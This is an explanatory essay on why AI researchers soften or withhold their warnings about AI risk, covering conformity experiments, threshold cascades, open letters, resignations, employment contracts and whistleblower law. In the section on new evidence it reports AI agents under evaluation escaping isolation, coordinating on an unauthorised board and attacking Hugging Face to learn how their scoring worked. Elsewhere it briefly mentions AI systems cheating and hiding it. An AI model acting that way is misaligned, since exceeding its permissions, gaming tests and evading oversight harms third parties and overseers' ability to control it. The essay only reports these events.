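Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, also claims that senior people in AI soften their views. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. Outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard, and his claim doesn't apply to everyone, since Amodei had already stated his own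 high estimate in public.

### Whether softening is a mistake

People who soften a warning usually think it will do more good that way, and they could be right. Soares describes SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose regulations strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have survived.

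Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz said AI regulation would put America behind China, and that J.D. Vance thought it would protect established companies from new competitors. Neither treated AI as a threat to human life. Soares thinks this was partly the drafters' fault, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners notice the mismatch. He admits the veto fits his friend's view as well as his own.

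In the comments on the post, one critic argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and would have won fewer supporters. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation. He added that hindsight might have changed his memory.

Another objection was to Soares's advice on how to talk about the danger. Soares believes that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of her fear teaches them that it is shameful, and they are more likely to take the danger seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. The critic answered that treating a contested claim as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and leaves them no chance to say they disagree. The critic recommended stating the concern plainly and pointing out which parts are contentious.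 Soares agreed that speakers shouldn't pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

A third commenter pointed out that a hedge can be sincere. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may believe that a badly designed attempt to halt AI would make matters worse. She cannot honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without explaining what kind of stop she means, so her answer will sound softened even though it is what she thinks. Comparing a person's public statements with Soares's would therefore exaggerate how much people soften their views, and the right comparison is with what the same person says in private.

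Soares's best evidence that bluntness works is the reception of his book, which predicts extinction in its title. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it publicly. The theory of softened warnings predicts this gap between private and public speech, though the private praise may also have been politeness toward the author.

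### Skeptics who keep quiet

Pressure can also work in the other direction. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, regard AI as an existential risk. In an online discussion among them, one skeptic described heavy social pressure within the movement to take the arguments for AI doom seriously. The skeptic said that people who privately think those arguments are nonsense will often say, diplomatically, that nobody can predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone but that the chance is worryingly high.

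The skeptic was answering someone who had complained that people who warn about AI say this same sentence in polite company when they believe something much worse. If both are right, the sentence may come from a frightened person who understates her worry or from a doubter who overstates his, and a listener cannot tell which. If enough people of both kinds repeat it, a moderately worried position will look like the consensus even if few people hold it.

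Another participant thought that both descriptions could easily be true, because skeptics restrain themselves inside the movement and believers restrain themselves outside it. A third, who leans toward skepticism, had not felt much pressure and said that people had mostly ignored his arguments rather than censored them. Someone replied that his risk estimates were close to the movement's median, which would make him a poor test of the pressure on skeptics. He answered that he differed from the others in more important ways, such as accepting some additional risk for faster progress.

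These few comments come from people who chose to join a discussion, so they can't show how common the pressure is. One participant also pointed out that if most people in a group want a $15 minimum wage, those who want none and those who want $40 will both feel pressure to moderate their views. Anyone far from the middle of a group will feel out of place, so reports of that feeling don't prove that the group treats dissent unfairly.

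Still, silence among skeptics could do as much damage as silence among people worried about AI risk. A safety researcher who keeps a good objection to herself so as not to lose friends leaves her colleagues more confident than they should be, which makes their warnings worse. Outsiders may then treat the number of safety researchers who seem to agree as evidence.

### An experiment on conformity and self-censorship

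In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) tested separately whether people tone down their opinions and whether they refuse to give them. They call the first conformity, also known as preference falsification, and the second self-censorship. They recruited 3,152 Americans online in 2021 and 2023 and asked for their opinions on two divisive subjects unrelated to AI: whether trans women should be allowed in women's sports, and whether many people are too sensitive about race. They then asked for permission to post each answer on a public Twitter page with the participant's name.

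The researchers never expected to publish any names, because they would have had to get them from a recruitment company that had refused such requests before. But only 13% of participants thought publication was extremely unlikely, so most had reason to take the question seriously.

Only 24% agreed to let the researchers publish their names, compared with about 40% of people with strongly progressive views. Conservative views were more common in the sample, but the people who held them were less willing to put their names to them. A reader of the Twitter page would therefore have thought the group was more progressive than it was.

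To measure conformity, Morales and Samahita told some participants about the possible publication while they were still giving their opinions, and told the others only afterwards. Those who knew gave answers further to the left by about 5% of the length of the scale. The effect was clearest on the second question, which they answered after seeing a request for permission to publish. The shift was small, and the overall result was statistically reliable only after the researchers adjusted for participants' age, politics and other characteristics.

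In a 2023 experiment on what reduces self-censorship, some participants read that a large share of an earlier group had agreed to publish their opinions under their own names (60% on the sports question and 67% on race), while others read that the share was small (13% and 7%). Willingness to publish was about 5 percentage points higher among those who read the large figures. Neither group knew which opinions the earlier participants had wanted to publish, so merely seeing others speak seems to encourage people. However, part of the gap may have come from the small figures discouraging people. In a follow-up that included a group shown no figure, the large figures raised willingness by 4.5 points compared with that group, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

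Some participants also read about people who had lost their jobs because of something they posted. On its own, this made little difference to their willingness to publish. But the large figures, which raised willingness by about 9 points among participants who hadn't read about the job losses, had no reliable effect among those who had. If the same is true of AI researchers, a colleague's example will do less to encourage those who fear for their jobs. Some employment contracts give researchers reason for that fear.

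One result counts against a simple explanation based on pluralistic ignorance. When participants guessed what others thought, they placed the opinion of the whole group further to the right than the opinion of those willing to publish, so they understood that public speech was skewed. AI researchers who have softened their own statements may similarly suspect that their colleagues have done the same, though they might still underestimate how much.

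The people who do speak up may be unusual in other ways too. In the experiment, people with moderate opinions were the least willing to publish, although many of them didn't care about the subject. In the interviews for *Public backlash against science communicators*, some participants said the most visible scientists are those willing to put up with sustained hostility. The interviewees rarely described self-censorship as total or permanent. Scientists turned down some media requests or left some platforms, and several who had withdrawn later returned.

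### Thresholds and cascades

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a tiny difference between two crowds can decide which of them acts. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose 100 researchers would all like to warn the public, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak. Their two warnings are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

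Now suppose that the researcher with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least one more warning. Only one person speaks instead of 100, though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would probably describe the first profession as terrified and dismiss the one speaker in the second as a crank.

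Experiments by Caviola and colleagues support the assumption that people are more reluctant to warn about a risk when no one else has. In Study 5, participants were much more likely to warn about a large but unlikely risk if others had already done so. The researchers attribute this to later warners not having to take all the blame. Study 6 simulated experts who disagreed about how likely a risk was. Those who thought it very likely were the most willing to warn, and their warnings could start a cascade among the rest.

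An example with invented numbers shows why disagreement helps break the silence. Five experts put the chance of a disaster at 45%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%. As in the earlier model, a lone warner gains 100 units of reputation if the disaster happens and loses 100 if it doesn't. Each new warner shares the credit or blame equally with those who warned before her, and she ignores anyone who might join later. Each expert's conscience makes speaking worth 20 units to her whatever happens, so she will speak once her expected loss of reputation is below 20.

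| Expert's estimate of the risk | Expected loss if she warns alone | Earlier warnings she needs | Expected loss after those warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 35% | 30 | 1 | 15 |
| 25% | 50 | 2 | 16.7 |
| 15% | 70 | 3 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 90 | 4 | 18 |

All five experts end up warning. If the expert who puts the risk at 45% retires, the other four stay silent. If all five had put the risk at 25%, the average of their estimates, each would have needed two others to speak first, and nobody would have spoken. The same average level of concern can therefore produce five warnings or none.

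When other experts also warn, each takes a smaller share of both the credit and the blame. For an expert whose estimate is below 50%, warning still hurts her reputation on balance, but the loss becomes small enough for her conscience to outweigh it, and she would never join if she had no conscience about the matter.

The audience can easily misread the result as agreement among five experts, even though the last of them to warn thinks there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen. The same process can also spread reassurance. In a profession where most people sound frightened, the first skeptic to call the danger exaggerated takes the most criticism, and the fifth takes much less.

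### The public statements of 2023 and 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre said that people could find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them.

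Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A thousand researchers could each tell a friend about their fears and still believe that they belonged to a small minority. A public list of names corrects this, because each reader also knows that the others can read it. It also gives some protection to people who speak up later. Soares advises people to ask a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates and the heads of the AI companies don't. That reply was much harder to give before the laureates and company heads had spoken publicly.

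A letter can also solve the problem of going first. If the organisers collect names privately and publish them all at once, even a researcher with a threshold of 50 can sign on the first day, provided she trusts that enough others will. The brevity of the 2023 statement helped too, since people could sign it without agreeing on how extinction would happen or what to do about it. But a signature reveals little about the signer's view, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both endorse the same sentence.

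In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI development. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and their joint text doesn't mention extinction.

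John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. The signatories said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that wants everyone to slow down needs to know that its rivals might agree, and those rivals need to know the same about it. Common knowledge would therefore be useful even if every signatory had been open about the risks for years.

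Some signatories went much further than the joint statement in their personal comments beside it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race toward an explosion in AI capabilities and said that survival required coordination to slow it down. People with far stronger views can therefore sign a mild statement alongside people who wouldn't have signed anything stronger.

The signatories may also include people who would have preferred not to sign. Amodei signed, and so did Anthropic's chief science officer and several of its other founders. Their signatures would have made it safer for a junior Anthropic employee to add her name, but they might also have made her worry that leaving it off would look like indifference to safety. Chief scientists and senior safety managers at other companies signed too. There is no evidence that anyone felt pressured, but Morales and Samahita's result makes it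 plausible that some people were influenced by how many of their colleagues signed as well as by the text.

Coxon's resignation two months later was different because he went first, alone and under his own name. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps on the posts Zeteo collected. Hubinger's post had about 40 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, compared with 24 million for Coxon's.

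Others followed within a day. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, replying to Hubinger's post, said that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid the many ways AI could go badly. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

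The sequence looks very much like a cascade. The first speaker had just given up his job, the second had a senior position in safety research, and a later one was answering the second. Their beliefs also differed, as one would expect if they had different thresholds for speaking out. But Zeteo was collecting experts who had issued warnings, so it would have left out a colleague who thought Coxon was talking nonsense. Such a colleague might also have stayed quiet that week because the timing seemed bad.

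Zeteo remarks that the employees sounded as though they had been holding in their fears, which seems only partly right. Turner wrote that preventing such a disaster had been his day job, so his concern can't have been much of a secret, and Amodei's estimate was public. Perhaps the new element was that current employees bluntly agreed, under their own names, with someone who had just accused their company of recklessness. Some readers still took the fear for marketing.

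### Whether new evidence changed minds

Experts may instead have spoken out because they had learned something new. The 2023 extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT was released and about two months after GPT-4. Researchers who had expected such systems to be decades away had good reason to revise their views, regardless of what their colleagues were saying.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that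 about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

How much this should change a person's mind depends on what she doubted. If she doubted that agents would escape their test environment, or that hundreds of them would cooperate without permission, she was wrong. Suppose she thought there was a 5% chance that advanced agents will be very hard to control, and that such an incident was five times as likely if they will be as if they won't. The incident should raise her estimate to about 21%, without any influence from her colleagues. If she doubted that AI would ever try to kill everybody, she has learned much less, because attacking a company to understand a test is still far from trying to kill everybody.

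New evidence can produce what looks like a cascade. When thousands of researchers read the same report in the same week, many may start talking at once even if none has heard the others. Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said that the speed of progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". These accounts support the explanation that new evidence prompted people to speak, although people may prefer to say that facts persuaded them than that they felt safer speaking alongside others.

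Critics of Soares made the same argument about Washington in 2025. One of them thought politicians had become more willing to discuss extreme risks almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023, and that his dinner was before the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress changed the discussion. He gave some credit to evidence of AI systems cheating and concealing it, and some to the people who had presented such evidence bluntly.

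In September 2026, Hubinger posted 83 minutes after Coxon. Nothing important about AI is likely to have come to light in that time, so Coxon's post almost certainly caused Hubinger to speak when he did. The timing doesn't show why Hubinger believed what he said, or whether he would have said it a year earlier. The summer's events could have lowered many people's thresholds for speaking out without anybody noticing, until one resignation was enough to prompt them.

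That combination would also explain why similar warnings since 2023 had less effect. But a supporter of the pure cascade explanation can answer that the earlier warnings failed because one person happened to have a threshold of 2 instead of 1. One weakness of the threshold model is that it can explain any outcome if nobody measures the thresholds in advance.

Evidence such as the break-in can also make speaking less risky for someone who was already worried, without changing what she believes. *Beyond fire alarms*, an essay about why groups fail to react to danger, argues that a fire alarm works partly by giving frightened people an excuse to leave the building without looking afraid. It also argues that such help usually comes in small steps, and that for other risks there seems to have been no single moment when worrying became acceptable.

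Earlier warnings may also shape how people respond to an incident. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a minor AI disaster ever leads humanity to halt the race to superintelligence, it will probably be because people had already begun to worry. On this view, the earlier warnings determined how people understood the break-in. Someone who had never heard of loss of control might have taken it for ordinary computer crime.

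Separating the explanations requires knowing what researchers believed before they spoke. An anonymous survey could measure their own estimate of the risk, their guess at their colleagues' average estimate, and their willingness to state their view in public. The same researchers would have to answer it repeatedly, perhaps every month, to show how their answers changed. If their own estimates rose after the reports on the break-in and public warnings followed, new evidence was probably the main reason they spoke out. If their own estimates stayed roughly the same while their guesses about colleagues and their willingness to speak jumped after Coxon's post, that would suggest a cascade.

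The organisers of the next open letter could test whether earlier signatures sway people by telling only some of those they invite how many have already signed, then comparing how many sign in each group. They could also ask everyone for an anonymous opinion of the text. If fewer people sign than privately agree, some are probably still afraid to speak. If more sign than agree, the letter is itself putting pressure on people to sign.

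## How contracts, pay and careers decide who can speak

Colleagues who speak first can spare an employee some of the blame for a false alarm, but she may still lose her job, her shares or her right to live in the country. Her employer can impose these losses before anyone knows whether her warning was right. In the earlier model, someone with 100 units of reputation to gain or lose, who gains nothing from attention, warns about risks above 50%. If she also loses 50 units at work for speaking, whether or not she is right, she warns only about risks above 75%. If she loses 100, she gains nothing overall by warning, even about a disaster she is certain will happen.

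### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing what she learns at work, and AI companies have good reasons to ask for one. Anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training it, could run the model without the company's safeguards. A researcher who published an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, even if she meant well. Confidentiality may also restrict employees from publishing reassuring results, such as tests showing that a model lacks a feared ability, as much as frightening ones.

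A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it is opinion or rests on public facts, so the need to protect secrets does little to justify it. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign one that lasted for life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024 and reported that former staff could not even mention that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never taken any back. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from them.

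If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the people who signed could not have known that it wouldn't. Outsiders unaware of the agreement could easily have taken a former employee's silence for contentment. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some people had also signed non-disparagement agreements with Anthropic, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

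Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let staff criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets.

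Their last request was for companies not to punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could reasonably object that the employee would be deciding for herself whether they had failed, and that nobody can undo a mistaken leak. The signatures support the complaint about pressure, though, because only one person still working at either company, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

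### Shares, visas and dismissal

OpenAI's exit terms threatened shares that people had already earned, but more often an employee who leaves gives up shares she has not yet earned. Companies typically hand over equity in stages, so a researcher with a $4 million grant spread evenly over four years forgoes $3 million if she leaves after one year. Companies do this mainly to stop competitors from hiring their employees away, but it also makes resigning in protest expensive, especially if the company's value is rising quickly.

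Foreign researchers who are dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, notes that people on an H-1B, an American visa for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job. It cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. The share who depend on a visa must be smaller, because some are now citizens or permanent residents. A well-known researcher could probably find another AI company to sponsor her in time, but she might hesitate to repeat there what got her dismissed.

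Outsiders can seldom tell why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern, but they concede that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. Whichever account is true, her former colleagues may have become more cautious.

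Under the LessWrong proposal, researchers would share the risk by promising to stop working on more capable AI for some number of months if enough of their peers at every frontier company made the same promise. A website would verify where they worked and publish a running total for each company under a code letter, but reveal names only once the totals were high enough. Researchers unwilling to walk out alone could still sign, and outsiders could see how many had signed even if the walkout never happened.

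According to the proposal, participants could lose their jobs, income, reputations and visas, and researchers in China might face government scrutiny. There may be no way to verify a work email address without risking alerting the employer. Every company has to reach the target, so too few signatures at one of them would block the whole walkout. Other researchers would refuse for reasons other than fear, such as thinking that their own work is safe or that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

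Those other reasons make a failed pledge hard to interpret. The proposal suggests that failure would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But if success and failure both count in favour of regulation, the pledge is a weak test of whether regulation is needed.

### Pressure without a contract

Hinton's departure from Google shows that an employer can inhibit someone without threatening him. The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton, then 75, had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said the same day that he wanted to do this without considering how his words would affect Google, and that he had not left to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also said that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so this was partly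 an ordinary retirement. Reporters tend to treat a famous employee's opinions as news about his employer, which gives him a reason to hold back even if his managers never ask him to.

Many university researchers need AI companies' grants, computing power or early access to models. A professor who hopes to renew a grant, or whose students hope for jobs at the company that awarded it, may soften her criticism without being asked. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a professor who takes a company's money may have already agreed with the company. The outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on companies even more directly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's AI safety law, notes that the law gives these evaluators no protection from retaliation.

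SB 53 includes a plan that could reduce academics' dependence on companies for computing power. The California law calls for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The plan takes effect only if the state funds it. The law also lets the university accept private donations for the cluster, so AI companies could help pay for it.

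Careers in AI safety, by contrast, discourage researchers from saying that the risk is small. Safety non-profits often depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and a company's safety team would shrink if managers decided there was little to worry about. A researcher in either place who concludes that the risk is small could lose her job or a grant by saying so. Whistleblower laws would not protect her, because they cover reports of danger or wrongdoing.

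### What the law protects in late 2026

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who believes her company is lawfully building something dangerous needs a law that also protects warnings about danger. California has such a law, the European Union has a partial equivalent, and a bill is before the US Senate.

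| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees who work on serious risks; all employees if they report a violation | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Who may receive the report | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Employer, authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Government and employer |
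| Does a future, lawful risk qualify? | Yes, if it is specific and catastrophic | Only if it amounts to a likely breach of the law | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. It lets employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report the danger even if no law has been broken and no harm has occurred yet.

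But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety team had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and reported it to the Attorney General. It was the right kind of event, because AI agents carried out a cyberattack without permission. But nothing made public suggests that it injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. To be sure of protection, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the same weakness could lead to something much worse.

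A warning about human extinction easily meets the law's threshold for deaths but may not be specific enough. An employee has a good claim if she can point to a particular model and a failed safety test, but probably not if she can say only that the whole race toward superintelligence will end badly, because the law covers danger from her own employer's activities.

LawAI worries that the threshold will deter whistleblowers, since nobody can calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers serious danger to even one person. It is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety risks. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

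The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* quotes a critic who said lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections to certain staff and threats. It also reports the opposite concern, that too many transparency requirements could put the leading companies at a competitive disadvantage. Some of the safety organisations that raised this concern receive money from AI firms.

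The law is stronger on proof. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. That would help employees in disputes like the one over the executive OpenAI fired, though the law might not cover her concerns. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large AI company, but a successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

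SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report to directors every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights. Any employee can report a violation of the law itself, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the ban on misleading statements would cover exaggerating the danger, so an employee who thinks her company is overstating its models' powers for publicity might also be able to report it.

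The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who use it, including contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. The directive covers breaches that have not happened yet if they are very likely to, but not dangers that break no law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can often describe a neglected danger as a breach. The directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. It works through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably offers little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

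The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has applied the same standard to government employees for decades, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

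The bill has many endorsements but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed only one of that committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

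If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which need not hurt a bill with several Democratic sponsors. Congress could also override California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft federal package that would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, though the draft contains its own whistleblower protections.

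Even the stronger laws mostly protect confidential reports, so an employee in California who tells a newspaper that AI could kill everyone still depends largely on her employer's tolerance.

### Subpoenas to outside critics

Critics can face legal bills even when they have no job at the company to lose. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on the non-profit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, which was then before the legislature. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin recalled that a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, and that they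 called the demands overly broad and intimidating.

OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. It suspected that Musk or other competitors were backing its critics, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that delivery by a sheriff is standard procedure. He adds that the company did not oppose SB 53 and only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

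This explanation is plausible for Encode, which had taken a side in the Musk case, and a company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is paying its critics. But Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which have no obvious connection to Musk's case. The explanation is also weaker for the Midas Project, another non-profit that received a subpoena. Its founder, Johnston, said the group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and that it had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's AI company.

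Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. If so, the subpoena could seriously harm a small organisation whether or not OpenAI meant to silence it. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, kept his job after publicly criticising the company's conduct in the dispute, but when he spoke out he called it "possibly a risk to my whole career".

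### Who can afford to speak

By the summer of 2026, employees could criticise the AI race quite openly, though they took little risk when their chief executive agreed with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes two OpenAI staff members who signed the July employee statement. One of them, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself said that the industry might have to pace AI development. By mid-September, he, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

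A better test of an employee's freedom to speak is whether she can safely object to her own company's decisions. Anthropic has tolerated Hubinger's blunt public criticism, but a junior employee on a visa might not expect the same treatment.

People risk the least by speaking if they have already left, have enough money or hold permanent university posts. Hinton had retired, and Bengio, who has also been prominent in warning about AI, is a professor. People who resign over safety are probably more worried than the colleagues they leave behind, so an audience that hears mainly from them will overestimate the concern inside the companies. Hearing only from current employees who speak under their own names may have the opposite effect. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left in 2024 has no inside experience of the systems that broke into Hugging Face.

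The LessWrong proposal suggests that the public may see researchers' decision to keep working on AI as a sign that the risks cannot be very serious. It is a weak sign, because a researcher may stay for her salary, her visa or the chance to make the technology safer. But it would also be wrong to assume that everyone who stays is secretly afraid, since many may think the work is worth doing.

Contractors are probably the hardest group to hear from. They may see a model fail in testing before anyone else does, yet they usually have less job security than employees, and SB 53 does not protect them if they report the failure.

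## What AI researchers say when they are surveyed

Open letters and resignations tell outsiders only about researchers who wanted to speak and felt able to. Surveys also reach researchers who would never sign a letter, and usually let them answer in confidence, so they partly test whether the public debate misrepresents the profession. Two large surveys asked researchers different questions, so both results can be right even though they seem to conflict. In one, about half of the researchers put the chance of AI causing extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In the other, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

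### Asking for a probability

The longest-running series of surveys began in 2016. AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk, has run it four times with almost identical questions, according to its *FAQ*. The main question is closed, meaning that the surveyors choose the subject and the form of the answer. Respondents state the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

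*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. About 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

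Newspapers simplified this result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covers a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and AI Impacts acknowledges it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. It suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents described other disasters in their written comments.

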